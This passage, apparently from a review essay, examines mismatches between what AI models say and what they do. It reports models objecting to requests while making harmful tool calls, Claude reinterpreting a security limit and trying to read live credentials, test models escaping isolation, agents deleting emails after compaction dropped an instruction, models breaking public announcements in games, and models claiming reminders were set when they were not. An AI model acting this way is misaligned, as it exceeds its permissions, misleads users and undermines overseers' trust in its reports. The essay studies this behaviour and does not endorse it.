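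The exact figure is uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and agreed with only two-thirds of the judge's mismatch labels. Correcting for the judge's errors gives an estimate of about 13 per cent, with a range of 5 to 24. The mismatch category also includes objections. In one case, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that it was illegal. A person who says "this is illegal" and does it anyway has acted badly but has not contradicted herself, since she never said she wouldn't.

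When Bonás and colleagues replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69 per cent of the mismatched ones changed something, such as a file or a list of candidates. So the model often refused or objected while making a call that would have had an effect. Loss from context is a less likely explanation, because the sessions were short and the model could still read its earlier messages and calls. But it may not have been able to read its earlier private reasoning, so it might have lost a resolution formed only there.

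Other researchers compare separate conversations. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models harmful requests in ordinary chat and matching requests with tools available. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10 to 52 per cent led to an unsafe call in the ordinary tool version. This is good evidence that a refusal in chat doesn't predict safe use of tools, but it doesn't show that a model broke its word, because the model had not first refused in the conversation where it used the tools. The tool versions were also worded differently, and one can't tell how much of the difference comes from sampling without repeating the chat requests.

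Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesise that safety training, which mainly rewards good text, has less effect on the process that selects tools. This fits well with their observation that GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply in place of a personal detail while passing the real detail to a tool. However, behaviour alone can't confirm the hypothesis.

### Acknowledging a limit and crossing it

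In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, as Shkolnikov recounts it, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their intended isolation and compromised other organisations' systems. He considers this strong evidence of capability and of a control risk, but not of deceptive agency, because the test supplied the goal and the surrounding software kept the models running. Establishing a mismatch between the models' words and acts would also require evidence that they had acknowledged the isolation limit before crossing it.

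One of Cartagena and Teixeira's records does show this. In its reasoning, Claude identified a request as an attempt to manipulate it and stated that it should not help bypass security. It then reasoned that the tools' own access controls could settle whether the user had permission, and tried to read four sets of live credentials. The software blocked the attempt.

Claude seems to have reinterpreted the limit in its reasoning, so that making the call no longer counted as crossing it. It had not simply forgotten the limit, which was still in the text a few sentences earlier, and the record does not suggest a concealed plan. This is closest to a decision made and then dropped, though one could also say that Claude had only stated a principle and had not yet decided about the credentials. A keyword search put 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs into this general category, but nobody measured how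 reliable the search was.

The loss of a limit from an agent's context is easier to test, because researchers can check whether the limit was still in the text. It can be lost through compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lost in Context Compaction*, after a reported incident in which an agent deleted someone's emails. They asked an agent built on GPT-OSS 120B to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until the user told it to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

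The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 28 of these (37 per cent), and in 2 of the sessions where the instruction survived (8 per cent). When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction was therefore a large part of the cause, but some agents deleted emails even when the instruction was present. They may have taken "continue" as permission.

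*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that agents never crossed the boundary when the shortened text kept the constraint, but did so 87 per cent of the time when it left the constraint out. Restoring the constraint prevented the violation in the same task.

Evidence from coding sessions is weaker. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined constraints that came up again after a summary. Agents violated 7 of the 24 constraints that the summary had dropped (29 per cent) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations happened before the first summary, so lost text can't explain them. Agents can evidently forget a constraint when a summary drops it, but it isn't clear how often that is the reason they violate one.

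### Announcements in games

Games let researchers compare what a model plans, announces and does. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play six games in groups of five, for ten rounds each. In every round, each player wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. In one game, the players split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering an expensive meal, but all are better off if everyone orders a cheap one.

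When all five players used the same model, the rate at which they broke their announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate in any game | Highest rate in any game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the player's private plan had already described the deviation more than 90 per cent of the time. Each player saw its own plan and announcement again before acting, so it is very unlikely that players deviated because the announcement was missing from their context. The best explanation is that these announcements were false when the models made them.

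The instructions encouraged a difference between plan and announcement, because they told the models to maximise their own outcome and asked separately what they planned to do and what they would say. The announcements were also not binding, so they do not count as declarations under the declaration criterion. Shi and colleagues add that a written plan may not reflect how the model actually reaches its choice. A model that always ordered the expensive meal would match its plan on every round even if the plan had no influence. Testing for that influence would require changing the plan, keeping the announcement the same and seeing which of the two the action followed.

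The volunteer's dilemma, in which somebody has to bear a cost or everyone loses, looked quite different. GPT-5.2 broke a fair number of its announcements, but only 4.5 per cent of these deviations appeared in its plan. Players heard all the announcements before acting, so one who had honestly offered to volunteer might learn that somebody else would do it. The model seems to have made a decision and dropped it when it got new information, which is often sensible.

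The restaurant game also shows that an announcement may reveal little about what a player will order. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they began by announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones. By the fourth round they were still ordering expensive meals, but announcing them honestly. Groups of Llama players usually announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left all of them better off than if they had kept their word.

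An earlier experiment is much harder to interpret as promise-breaking. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in single rounds of the same games and found that they departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. But the researchers had assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations, and most of the reasoning the models wrote when departing from them showed no awareness of breaking a promise. The most likely explanation is that the models had never decided to do what they announced.

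### Promises that nothing could carry out

A statement about what one will do can be false when made, even if the speaker has no plan to do otherwise. Searle held that a promise is defective if the speaker can't do what he promises. A model may promise to send a reminder when it has no means of sending one, whereas the seller in *Lucy v. Zehmer* owned the farm he agreed to sell.

*Empty Commitments* measures how often models promise actions they can't take or claim to have already taken them. It tested four small open models on 293 requests for things such as reminders and return calls. The models had no tools and no information about when they would run, and they failed in 45.9 per cent of their replies. Most failures were promises, and the rest were claims such as "Reminder set". The software that detected the failures sometimes flagged acceptable replies, but even on a cautious count the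 rate was at least 31.5 per cent.

Telling the models that they ran only when the user wrote to them, and couldn't act in between, lowered the rate to 25 per cent. This suggests that the models made many of the promises because they didn't take account of their own set-up, and we needn't suppose that they meant to mislead anyone. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies in the original condition, though it also judged the replies.

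When the four small models did have a scheduling tool, 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed a tool call still came without one, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. The models could have kept these promises when they made them. But unless something makes the model run again, it has to arrange the reminder before its turn ends. If it says "I'll remind you at nine" and stops there, no reminder is scheduled. The reply doesn't show whether the model had decided to set the reminder and left out the step, or had only written what helpful assistants usually write.

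### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those they reveal by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its choices in detailed scenarios. For example, a model might rank honesty above kindness when asked in general, but choose a kind lie when the scenario involves a friend's bad poem.

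A conflict between a stated principle and a choice in a described scenario is weaker evidence of a mismatch between words and actions than a refusal followed by a tool call, because a general principle is not a decision about a particular case and the choice is still only text. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) comes closer to measuring action, since its 20 models had to perform the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks.

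The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which concerns preferences, unlike Cartagena and Teixeira's similarly titled paper, varied whether models could give a neutral answer. When models could answer neutrally while stating their values, their stated preferences agreed much better with their forced choices in scenarios. When they could also answer neutrally in the scenarios, many consistently chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the agreement fell to around zero or below.

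Much of the apparent gap between the values models state and the choices they make may therefore come from forcing them to choose when they have little or no preference. Someone asked to name their favourite of two identical pens on Monday and again on Friday might give different answers without seeming inconsistent. Because the result changes so much with the options offered, no single figure is a sound measure of the gap. To show that a model had gone against a real preference, researchers would first have to show that it gives the same answer when it can say it has none.
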